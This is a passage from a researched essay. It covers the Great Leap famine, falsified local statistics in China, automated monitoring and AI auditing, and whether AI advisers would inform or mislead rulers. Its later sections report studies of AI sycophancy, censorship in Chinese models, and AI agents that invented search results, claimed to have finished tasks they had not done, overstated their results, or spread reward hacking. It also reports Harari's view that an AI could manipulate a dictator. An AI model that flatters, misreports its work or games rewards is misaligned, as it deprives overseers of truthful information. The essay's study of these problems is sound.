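Mao's role is clearest in the timing. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun had wanted slower growth in 1956, and under either of them China would probably not have attempted the Leap. Mao alone turned the Lushan meeting, which was meant to moderate the Leap, into a purge. But famines also happened under Stalin and North Korea's Kim Jong Il, who were very different men, so Mao's character can't be the whole explanation.

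Mao was also able to do this only because the party's rules gave his colleagues no safe way to stop him. In *Amartya Sen on China and India* (2013), Sen argues that good government without democracy is a matter of luck. Authoritarian rulers made sensible decisions in South Korea and Taiwan, but not in North Korea and Cambodia. On this view, blaming Mao partly means blaming the party, since a system that depends on its leader's judgement will sooner or later have a leader with bad judgement.

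South Korea and Taiwan are also evidence against planning. Both were dictatorships for decades, but they had markets and private farms, and neither had a famine in those years. Planning made China's mistakes unusually deadly because it left villagers with few ways to save themselves. But planning alone was not enough to cause mass starvation. The Soviet Union had no famine in its last four decades, and most of Eastern Europe's planned economies never had one.

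The famine therefore depended on a leader who wanted the Leap, a party that could not restrain him and an economy in which his mistakes directly deprived farmers of food. Removing any one of these in 1959 would probably have saved millions of lives. China has since given up communes and compulsory grain deliveries, so the same farming mistakes would now do far less harm. But the party's lower levels still answer to the higher ones, and a future leader could again stop his colleagues from correcting his mistakes in other areas of policy.

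## Whether automatic measurement and AI can stop false reporting

Local governments in China still send false figures to their superiors. An official notice published by Xinhua, *中央层面树立和践行正确政绩观学习教育工作专班、中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起政绩观偏差问题* (2026), describes three recent cases. The party's anti-corruption body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, issued the notice in June 2026 jointly with the working group that runs a campaign on the "correct view of political performance".

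Officials in the southern city of Nanning added 2.83 billion yuan (about $417 million) to the city's 2024 revenue by charging three city-owned companies for 15 plots of land it had already given them for free. They altered the original documents, replacing a price of zero with prices between 840,000 and 500 million yuan. The finance department recorded the companies' payments as revenue, then returned the money as compensation for land. It repeated this 18 times for one plot.

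Officials in a district of Jiuquan, in the north-western province of Gansu, wanted ornamental water in a sports park. They relabelled a footpath as a maintenance road and the park's water supply as pollution control, and so obtained 55.95 million yuan from central government bonds meant for underground pipes. The islands and viewing platforms they built now obstruct floodwater. In Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, officials used invented contracts and inflated assets to borrow through two companies. In December 2024 they falsely told their superiors that they had cleared these hidden debts.

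Wei (2026), in *Just how far are China's local officials going*, calls these the clearest examples yet of what the campaign targets. The notice blames the officials' outlook. It accuses some of playing "number games" for quick results, and tells cadres to study harder and to collect revenue without padding it. Caixin's *Nanning Inflated Fiscal Revenue by $417 Million Through Land-Fee Scheme* (2026) instead points to a long property slump, which has destroyed much of cities' income from land while they remain under immense pressure to meet economic targets.

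If Caixin is right, a campaign to change officials' attitudes will not achieve much. An official who expects trouble for missing a target and thinks nobody will check the figures has the same reason to lie as a county secretary had in 1958. Automatic measurement could change this by making lies easier to detect.

### Air monitors

The best evidence comes from air pollution. Since 2005 the central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets. For years the cities supplied the readings themselves, but then it introduced automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the change to measure how much pollution the cities had been hiding.

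They searched news reports for the exact day on which each of 123 cities switched to automatic monitoring, and compared readings from just before and after that day at 654 stations. Automating a monitor doesn't change the actual pollution, so a jump in the reported level on that day shows how far the earlier reports were from the truth. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles less than ten micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher.

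The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives the average rise in reported pollution as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30 per cent of the level after automation. (A 35 per cent rise on the old level would be 26 per cent of the new one, so the two figures roughly agree.) Reported pollution rose in more than 70 per cent of the cities, and in 33 of them the rise was too large to put down to chance. A difference between the old and new instruments is unlikely to explain this, because it should have raised the figures nearly everywhere. People also began to search online for face masks and air filters, presumably because they now knew how polluted the air was.

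Local officials soon found ways to lower the readings. Some sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the environment ministry therefore took control of the stations from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. The ministry paid the running costs itself and assigned each firm cities in several provinces, so that none would get too close to local officials.

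*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that the cities then started giving these firms other work. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came entirely from cities whose leaders were under 58, and so far enough from retirement to be promoted again.

After a city signed such a contract, the pollution recorded at its monitoring stations fell, but satellite measurements showed no change. Officials also took less action over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station and more against firms farther away, which tended to be smaller and cleaner. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's gains in these cities.

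That range is wide, and satellites measure air quality less precisely than ground stations, so they could miss a small improvement. But a real improvement would not explain why only leaders who could hope for a promotion sought out the monitoring firms. The automatic monitors did stop officials from simply writing down a lower number, but they still had to be maintained by people who wanted contracts.

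### Night-time light

Satellite data are harder to falsify because satellites have no local maintenance staff. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the economic growth that governments reported with the growth in artificial light that satellites recorded at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

Light and output tend to grow together, so the relationship between them in democracies can be used to check the figures autocracies report. Suppose 10 per cent more light goes with 3 per cent more reported output in democracies, but 4 per cent more in autocracies. The extra point is probably exaggeration. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so one that grew by 2 per cent would report 2.7. After twenty years of this, its economy would look about 15 per cent larger than it was.

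Differences in economic structure and development, such as any greater reliance on heavy industry in autocracies, do not explain the gap, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* The gap is also wider where governments have more reason to exaggerate. Martinez says in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* that autocracies inflate their figures for public investment and government spending, which nobody outside can verify, but not their trade figures, because other countries can check them.

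This is persuasive evidence about autocracies on average, but it can't prove that a particular government lied in a particular year. The measure also works only for things that give off light, so it could not have detected hunger in Chinese villages in 1959, where few people had electricity.

### China's AI auditors

China has used AI to watch its own officials for more than a decade. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's disciplinary bodies developed a system that its researchers called "Zero Trust" (Chen, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, 2019). It could search more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a contract won by an official's relative. It could also check satellite images for whether a village had built a road it had received money for. The program calculated the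 probability that an action was corrupt and alerted the authorities if the probability passed a set level.

According to Chen's report, the system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. It ran in only 30 counties and cities, all poor and far from the centres of power, because its developers wanted to avoid large-scale resistance from officials. Even so, the governments of Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan, switched it off. One of the researchers suggested that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". The governments did not comment, so this explanation comes only from people who worked on the system.

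Officials have since taken up AI much more widely. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes how inspectors in the city of Suihua used DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, to examine old-age subsidies in March 2025. Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* covers national guidelines from early 2026 that call for using AI to detect collusion in public tenders. It also cites an earlier case from Zhejiang, in which an AI system's warning led investigators to a state asset administrator who had taken bribes from bidders. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

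The table adds local cases from an essay by Lü Jingsheng, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*. It also adds national cases from the environment ministry, which Cui (2026) reported in November in *Advanced tech enabling eco enforcement*.

| Place and subject | What the system looked for | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suihua, old-age subsidies | Payments to people who had died | Three dead recipients, and officials involved in the fraud | RSIS |
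| Xuyong county, public tenders | Odd winning bids over almost ten years | 35 suspicious bids; cases against seven people | Cowhig |
| Jingmen, party inspections | Irregularities, using 43 data models | Over 3,900 suspicious entries, which produced 85 leads | Cowhig |
| Nationwide, vehicle emissions tests | 20 kinds of suspected cheating | Leads involving over 2,300 testing agencies, about 70 per cent accurate | Cui |
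| Nationwide, water pollution | Signs in satellite images and social media posts | Nearly 2,800 leads; over 2,100 problems dealt with | Cui |

These results come from people with an interest in reporting success. Lü was arguing for more AI, on a platform close to China's Maoist left, and the environment ministry was describing its own work. A 70 per cent accuracy rate is useful to an inspector who can check each lead, but it does not measure how much cheating the models missed. The ministry also cited satellite data in which nitrogen oxides near motorways fell by 5.1 per cent while road freight grew by 2.5 per cent. The satellite data are better evidence because no testing agency supplied them, though newer lorries might also explain the fall.

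AI should be good at catching schemes like Nanning's. Each payment in the loop was real, so an auditor who only compared the city's revenue with its bank statements would have found nothing wrong. A program that also had access to the companies' accounts could easily detect the same money leaving and returning 18 times.

All these systems are used to find firms and lower officials who break rules the centre wants them to keep. None of them measures whether one of the centre's own policies is doing harm. The ministry passes its leads on water pollution to local authorities, much as the Central Committee forwarded letters about hunger to the Shandong party committee in 1959. This may work well enough for a polluted river, but it would be a poor way to handle a complaint about the local authorities themselves.

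### The case for optimism

Some economists think AI could give a central government far better knowledge than planners have ever had. Hayek argued that much useful knowledge stays with the people on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) say that AI weakens his argument because it turns local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and lets the headquarters process far more of that data than any group of people could.

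Their model has one headquarters and N local managers. Central control is certain to produce more if:

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here λ is how many times more a manager's effort yields when headquarters coordinates it with other managers' efforts. K is the number of local units whose information headquarters can process, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the effort's value that a manager could achieve alone.

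If a country has 30 provinces, α is 0.2 and the centre can process information from only six provinces, coordination has to make local effort about six times as productive before central control is sure to be better. If AI lets the centre process information from all 30, coordination only has to make local effort about 21 per cent more productive.

The model leaves out lying, however. Its managers may put in too little effort, but any knowledge that can be transferred reaches headquarters intact. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, objects that planners with AI would still need truthful information from people who might prefer to hide it or game the measures. AI that made local knowledge easier to send in 1958 would not have made it any safer to report a true harvest figure.

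A more relevant example from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig is the American retailer Walmart, which from 1987 linked all its shops to headquarters by satellite. Managers there could follow the sales of each product as they happened. A shop's tills record what it sells, whatever the shop manager would like to report. Data that people produce simply by doing their work is much harder to falsify than a form they fill in for a superior.

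Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could equally move power away from the centre by giving local people skills that only headquarters used to have. He also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about command economies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI trained on past data works less well in rare situations, though they expect this weakness to shrink. They warn that concentrated economic control can lead to concentrated political power.

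In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman describes how honest AI advisers could help both national leaders and frightened local officials. An adviser to the leaders could work out from conflicting reports what was happening lower down, and warn them how a hidden problem might damage the country and their own position. Another could tell a local official what the country's interests required. An official who followed this advice could point to it if anyone complained, and would have less reason to play a problem down.

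Independent measurement could reduce false reporting. In Prendergast's model of yes men, a cadre who measured 200 jin per mu would report 400 to a superior who believed the yield was 600. If the superior relied instead on an independent estimate of 230, the cadre would report 215, which is close to the truth and would still make him look competent.

But an adviser's recommendation protects an official only if superiors accept it as an excuse, and being right did not protect Peng Dehuai. Shulman also expects leaders to look worse if they ignore advice that everyone knows about, but this pressure would be much weaker in a state that kept the advice secret. And an AI trained to flatter or censor would not give leaders or local officials the benefits Shulman describes.

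### Beijing in the autumn of 1959, with satellites

Suppose that in September 1959, a month after the purge of Peng, the central government had had satellites that could estimate every county's harvest to within 10 per cent before the collectors set out in October, and automatic audits of the grain entering and leaving every granary and railway station. The five steps of corrective feedback would have fared very differently.

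*Noticing the harm.* This step had not failed badly. Villagers knew they were hungry, and provincial officials knew that grain was short. The equipment would still have helped, because planners could have calculated how much grain each county had left per person after the state took its share. They would have seen that some of the most productive counties were in the greatest danger, which the harvest figures alone would not have shown.

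*Reporting it to the top.* Satellites would have greatly improved this step by giving a harvest figure within weeks, without relying on county secretaries. Officials normally needed more than a year to settle on one. The real harvest was 170 million tons, so the estimate would have been between 153 and 187 million, clearly below the previous year's 200 million. But someone would still have had to report this to Mao, and the head of a satellite office might have been no braver than the chief statistician was. Deaths would also have remained hidden, because crop images and granary records don't include them.

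*Believing the report.* Mao assumed that peasants were hiding the missing grain. A credible estimate of a small harvest would have undermined this assumption by showing that the grain had never been grown. He could still have blamed the instruments, or accepted the number and called the shortage temporary, as he did at Lushan. In 1958 he believed the report of nearly 24,000 deaths in Yunnan but concluded that the problem was over.

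Satellites could not have made leaders willing to change course, because cutting procurement in October 1959 would still have meant admitting that Peng Dehuai's criticism of the Leap was partly right. If anyone could have seen the failed harvest on a map, it might have become as easy to discuss as the floods of 1954 and 1956, but in late 1959 the party was punishing the people who would have had to start that discussion, as part of its campaign against "right deviation".

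*Carrying out the change.* If the leaders had been willing, the audits would have helped them a great deal. They could have used the audits to check that collectors really took less grain and that relief reached the villages. In parts of Shandong, relief had still not reached them by the autumn of 1961. The satellite estimates would not have had to be perfect to be useful. The table returns to the imaginary country where regions A and B and a city each need 100 tons of grain. In a bad year, A harvests 200 tons and B harvests 136, and planners now set quotas from the estimates.

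| Error in both estimates | A keeps | B keeps | City receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 10 per cent too high | 103 | 110 | 123 |
| 20 per cent too high | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Everyone has enough as long as the estimates are less than about 14 per cent too high. Uneven errors are more dangerous, because if the planners overestimate only A's harvest, any error above 9 per cent leaves A short.

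If the leaders had remained unwilling to change course, automatic measurement could have led to more deaths. Audits would have exposed the granary stocks that provincial officials were quietly returning to hungry villages, and satellites would have found the fields that some village cadres in Anhui had kept out of the records. Better information would have made relief more effective, but it would also have helped the government procure grain, which it was still doing in October 1959.

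On balance, the equipment would probably have saved lives if someone had dared to use its harvest estimates. Mao did react to specific numbers, and colleagues such as Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun could have used an estimate to argue for imports a year earlier than they did.

### Who controls the alarm

Cowhig introduces Lü's enthusiastic essay by warning that how automated auditing works in practice depends on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal. This is the most serious objection to the hopes for AI auditing, and one of Lü's own examples shows why. In Yuechi county, Sichuan, a system flagged a nursing home for spending 20 per cent more per resident than the county average, and investigators found that its deputy director had invented care subsidies. The system would have missed the fraud if the threshold had been set at 25 per cent. It would also have missed it if every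 home in the county had been cheating to the same extent, because the average would have risen too.

The second problem would have been disastrous in 1958, when exaggeration was the norm. A program looking for unusual reports would have flagged Jilin, the province that exaggerated least, and officials would have gone there to search for hidden grain.

The obvious remedy for false reporting is to use measurements that officials do not produce. A satellite estimate would have shown that Jilin's report was close to the truth and the others were not. Comparing ground stations with satellites also revealed the collusion over air monitors, because only the ground stations recorded cleaner air.

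Another response is to take control of the system away from the people it monitors. Three local governments could switch off Zero Trust because it was an experiment that depended on their cooperation. The environment ministry's vehicle data now goes to national as well as provincial and municipal platforms, so a single city would presumably find it harder to opt out. The inspectors who reported on Xinyang in 1960 were also independent of the province. Such independence can weaken, as it did with the air monitors. The ministry could forbid its monitoring firms to take other work from the cities they monitor, although Fisman and colleagues suspect that fewer firms would have bid for the job under that rule.

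These replies work when the centre wants the truth and local officials do not, but they don't help when the centre itself dislikes the result, because its control of the data then becomes part of the problem. Stalin's government disliked the figures from the 1937 Soviet census and had the officials in charge of it executed. If a machine had done the counting, no one would have been executed over the result, but the government could have discarded it just as easily.

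Publishing the data offers some protection, since a government can't quietly change a number that people have already seen. Public air readings let people in polluted cities protect themselves, even if their mayors didn't want the pollution known. But data stays public only as long as the government allows it. Fisman and colleagues discovered the dealings between cities and monitoring firms in a public database of government contracts that went back to 2015. Since 2024, the public has been able to see only the last three years of records, so an outsider starting today could not repeat their study of the 2016 reform.

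## How AI advice could mislead a ruler

Satellites and audits can give a government better measurements, but someone still has to interpret them for the ruler. An AI adviser could read every county's reports overnight and answer questions about them. Since 2018, writers have disagreed about whether such a system would make a dictator better informed or more deluded.

### Harari and his critics

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known case that AI favours dictators in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He treated democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. A democracy spreads decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship makes them in one place. In the twentieth century nobody at the centre could process all the incoming information, which Harari considered one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States. He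 argued that AI could process it, and that machine learning improves with more data, so a government with full records on a billion people should get better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. Concentrating information had been the dictatorships' main handicap, but Harari thought it might become their "decisive advantage". He added that AI was frightening because it would probably always obey its masters.

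Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, replied that AI does not solve the dictator's main problem, which is bad feedback. Every government has to find out whether its policies worked. In a democracy, voters, newspapers and opposition parties provide much of the answer. An autocrat has silenced most of them and relies on figures such as economic growth, which officials falsify because their careers depend on them. His ideology also influences what a machine learning system looks for and how officials interpret the results. A system meant to reveal what people think without an election or an open debate therefore tends to confirm the ruler's prejudices. He acts on the results, and his actions produce more data with the same bias.

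One example from Farrell and colleagues is a program that learns to identify dissidents from arrest records. If the police have mostly arrested members of one group, the program will flag that group. The police then arrest more of them, and the new records seem to prove the program right. This also happens in democracies, but victims there can protest and sometimes get redress. In an autocracy, the officials probably share the program's bias, and nobody can safely point it out. Farrell and colleagues also expected automated censorship to delete complaints that would have alerted leaders to their mistakes. They mention the famine as an earlier result of Beijing's blindness.

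A year later, Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and restated the problem as a trade-off. A government that punishes complaints makes it harder for people to organise against it, but it also stops learning what they are angry about. This is why some autocracies run opinion polls that only officials may read. Farrell argued that machine learning does not remove this trade-off, because the program is trained on what people dare to say in public after decades of censorship.

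A reader objected in a comment on Farrell's post that the party has ruled China since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion, and so may not need any. The famine supports this objection only in that the party stayed in power despite it. But a government that can survive terrible mistakes has less reason to look for them.

Harari has since accepted part of the criticism. In Gardels's interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, from shortly before the 2024 American election, he presented his old claim as a prominent hypothesis with a serious weakness. He said a "Leninist AI" that processed everything in one place would sooner or later make terrible mistakes and have no mechanism to correct them.

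Harari no longer expects AI to obey, either. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he warned that autocrats who gave AI too much power could become its puppets. To take over a dictatorship, an AI would have to manipulate only one paranoid person, whereas in the United States it might also face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. Harari called AI a tool in 2018, but in October 2026 he told a London audience that AIs are "agents, not tools", according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

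Harari and Farrell now both think dictators are vulnerable because their mistakes go uncorrected. Harari fears an AI clever enough to manipulate the ruler, while Farrell thinks even an ordinary AI could mislead him because frightened people have already distorted its data. Researchers can look for this second problem in today's systems.

### Learning from frightened people

Suppose a government estimates hunger by having an AI system read what villagers post online. Hungry villagers who are afraid to complain post that all is well. The figures in this table are invented.

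| Year | Villagers who are hungry | Hungry villagers who dare to complain | Hunger the system reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 in 2 | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 1 in 5 | 6% |
| 3 | 40% | 1 in 10 | 4% |

Hunger doubles while the reported figure falls by more than half. The ruler concludes that his policy is working and that the people still complaining are troublemakers. He punishes them, which frightens the rest. Reading a hundred times as many posts would not help, because those posts would leave out the same complaints.

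In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts showed that censorship can affect what language software learns. They compared software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with software trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The software trained on Wikipedia placed "democracy" closer to "stability", while the software trained on Baidu Baike placed it closer to "chaos". The software learned these associations from which words appeared near each other in the text, without anyone programming them in.

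Yang then studied how self-censorship affects the state's own censorship tools. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a Chinese company's political-sensitivity model. People who censor themselves rarely write the things a censor needs to recognise, so a program for detecting discontent had little to learn from their posts. In Yang's simulations, more Weibo posts hardly improved the program, but posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which was uncensored, improved it significantly. This remedy is limited, though, because people writing on Twitter could not tell Beijing whether a particular county was short of food.

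Fear distorts some kinds of data less than others. A camera can record a queue outside a food shop even if nobody in the queue would dare to complain. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argue that surveillance may help Chinese AI research by supplying very large datasets. They also describe how Chinese censors in the early 2010s left much criticism of the government online and mainly deleted posts that could lead to collective action, which let the central government keep learning from complaints. Without some independent information, they note, the central government might come to depend completely on regional officials, as it largely did in 1959.

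### What Chinese models answer

Chinese language models seem to be stricter than those censors were. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested requests that varied in political position and in how likely they were to help people organise. The Chinese models refused far more often when a request involved mobilising people, even for a lawful and peaceful activity that supported the government. But they also refused 42 per cent of anti-government requests that had little potential for collective action. When asked to classify such criticism instead of responding to it, the three models that completed the task correctly classified it as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time.

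A model that refuses to write a complaint for a citizen might still summarise other people's complaints for a minister, so these refusals do not prove that the central government's own advisers would miss such complaints. The classification result suggests that such models could sort complaints quite well.

A smooth, official-sounding answer can be more misleading than a refusal, which at least lets the user know that something is missing. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 model, in Chinese, how many pupils had died in badly built schools during the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. The answer followed state media coverage from 2008, describing how quickly the government had mobilised and how effectively it had dealt with the problem. A leader who received such an answer would learn about the relief effort but not about the schools. The Yunnan report of 1958 similarly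 left Mao thinking that his officials had solved the problem.

There is less evidence on the famine itself. In June 2023 Pan and Xu compiled 145 questions in matching Chinese and English versions for *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*. One question is about the "Great Chinese Famine" in English and the "three years of difficulty", a milder name, in Chinese. They counted it among 30 less sensitive questions, which Chinese models answered at about the same length as most foreign models did. They also found minimal censorship of historical events in general. But a long answer can still be misleading, for example by attributing the famine to the weather, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

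A newer test looked for false answers as well as refusals. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) questioned models from Qwen, the AI family of the Chinese company Alibaba, about twelve sensitive topics. Their companion post, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge*, lists the Great Leap Forward among them. From 960 questions, they selected the 100 that one Qwen model answered least accurately, with at least two from every topic. The model therefore answered at least some questions about the Leap badly, but the selection doesn't show how often. Qwen models sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so they had learned facts that they usually suppressed.

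The American group MRC Free Speech America reports that DeepSeek's chatbot began to answer a question about deaths under Mao, then erased its answer. This is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see, because the group campaigns against censorship and wrote the question in code.

Chinese chatbots do not reliably answer more frankly in English. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders tested three of them on about 30 topics and received almost identical responses in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. One answer expressed confidence that "under the leadership of the Party and the government" such problems could be solved. But when the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, the chatbot called them vocational training centres, whereas in English it produced 677 words on mass detention and abuse. It deleted the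 English text two seconds later, presumably because a separate filter had caught it.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 comparison of how often models refuse to answer questions about political figures, found that Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while the American models Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some models may have refused because they did not recognise the person. None of these tests shows what the newest Chinese models answer about the famine in either language. The older results suggest that a user is more likely to get an incomplete or official account than a refusal.

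### Advisers that agree with their users

A model can also mislead a ruler without political censorship. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This encourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Prendergast's yes men did the same thing, but they did it to keep their jobs.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues measured this in *SycEval* (2025) by disputing three leading models' answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models gave way in 58 per cent of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15 per cent of all cases the models switched to a wrong one. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered competition theorems to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, which did best, still went along with the false statement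 29 per cent of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact rates are out of date.

An AI's agreement also affects the user's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated that advice as better and were more willing to use the model again.

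Rathje and colleagues found something similar for politics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025). After a short conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. They considered this chatbot unbiased and one that disagreed with them heavily biased.

An adviser can flatter a ruler without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths, tested this with a version of a classic puzzle in which people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and only try examples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12, so they never discover that any rising numbers would do. In the experiment, 557 people received help from AI. Ordinary models made them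 more confident without bringing them closer to the rule, and models instructed to flatter had much the same effect. People who saw examples drawn without regard to their guess discovered the rule five times as often.

An agreeable AI adviser could have kept Mao attached to his theory that peasants were hiding grain for a long time. Some villagers really were hiding grain, so the adviser could have given him true examples every day. He needed to hear about villages where cadres had searched and found nothing.

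These experiments involved ordinary people and mostly short conversations. A head of government has other advisers and more at stake, which might make him more careful. But those advisers may be frightened of him, and if the AI agrees with them, he could easily mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

### Agents that overstate their results

A government might also use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and report back, though not always truthfully. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that invented search results, and OpenAI's o3, which reported completing tasks it had not done.

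Epoch AI, a research group, found a less blatant form of exaggeration in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one designed by humans, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

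Such habits can spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating to get credit for a task. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they continued to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

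This looks very much like the yield contest of 1958. In both cases a false result spread because others had seen it succeed.

The comparison is weaker on motive. Cadres feared punishment and hoped for promotion, whereas Vaid's agents had no careers and could not be purged, so making subordinates less afraid, the usual remedy for the dictator's dilemma, would not necessarily make agents honest. Official claims about the 1958 harvest shrank in early 1959, when Mao eased the pressure on cadres. In Vaid's experiments, rejecting the teammate's cheat gave the other agents little protection.

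However, AI agents are much easier to test than cadres. Mao could not repeat a harvest with new county secretaries, but an operator can give the same task to agents that have never been in contact, inspect their records, or replace the whole team without harming anyone.

If every province used the same model, the provinces might also exaggerate by similar amounts. In 1958 the exaggerations varied too widely to correct by reducing every province's figures by the same proportion. A uniform exaggeration would be easy to correct once somebody measured it, but harder to notice, because no province would stand out.

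### A candid model for the ruler alone

A ruler could give the public a censored model and order a candid one for himself. This would be a more capable version of the secret opinion poll, and it is at least partly feasible. Casademunt and colleagues made Qwen models more truthful by showing them 16 truthful answers on other subjects, or by training them on general examples of honesty. Some of the best methods also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and a much larger Qwen model. Instructing a model to be completely honest was not among the most reliable methods, and no method eliminated every false answer. A government that built its own model would have an easier task than these researchers, because it could avoid training the model to censor instead of having to undo that training.

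It is less certain that the ruler would want such a model. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and a ruler can replace an adviser he dislikes more easily than they could. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* gives another reason for doubt. In its model of dictatorship, which it applies to cases such as the Great Leap, repression makes a dictator safer for now but makes losing power later worse for him. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes worse decisions as a result.

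An AI adviser might spare him that choice, since it has no faction and no ambition to succeed him. But if Harari is right about manipulation, a ruler has as much reason to fear a brilliant AI as he does a brilliant general. Mao did eventually look for candid advisers by sending his bodyguards to their home villages, but only after the Xinyang report in October 1960.

A ruler who wanted candour would also have to check that he was getting it. His engineers might be too frightened to deliver a model that criticised him, and a flattering model could seem unbiased to him. Casademunt and colleagues found that a censored model could identify its own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model, so the ruler could have the model check its own answers. But they tested this on subjects for which they already had a list of correct facts, and nobody would have such a list for a famine in progress.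 The ruler could send trusted people to weigh the grain in a few randomly chosen counties and compare their results with the model's answers. This would work if nobody warned the counties, but he would again depend on people willing to bring him bad news.

The ruler would then have to decide who else could read the AI's answers. If he kept them secret, his ministers could not use them to argue for a change of policy, and he could ignore them without anyone knowing. If he shared them, every official would see criticism of his policy and have to guess whether it was safe to agree. Peng Dehuai's private letter became a test of loyalty once Mao had it printed for the whole Lushan conference. An AI's memo could become the same kind of test for the people who read it, even though the AI itself could not be purged.

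Keeping the candid model secret would also leave the lower levels of government with the public model. County officials would use it to draft their reports, and it might refuse to describe a policy failure or describe it in official terms. The ruler's model would then base its assessment of the county on those reports.

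## Whether a Leninist state with advanced AI would correct a catastrophic mistake

Even with an accurate and candid AI adviser, the fourth step of corrective feedback, the willingness to change course, would depend on the ruler. Suppose a Leninist party controls advanced AI that can do most of a government's intellectual work and is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues its controller's aims. Writers on AI have debated whether such a state could make a mistake as large as the Great Leap Forward, mostly in short, informal posts on the websites Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Few of them claim expertise on China.

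### The forum debate

OscarD, who works on international AI governance, would rather see the United States lead in AI than China, but doubts that the Chinese Communist Party would accidentally starve its people again. OscarD argues in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025) that central planning has done badly because no central office could process information as well as a market. A superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might be able to, so a state that used one would probably avoid blunders like the Leap.

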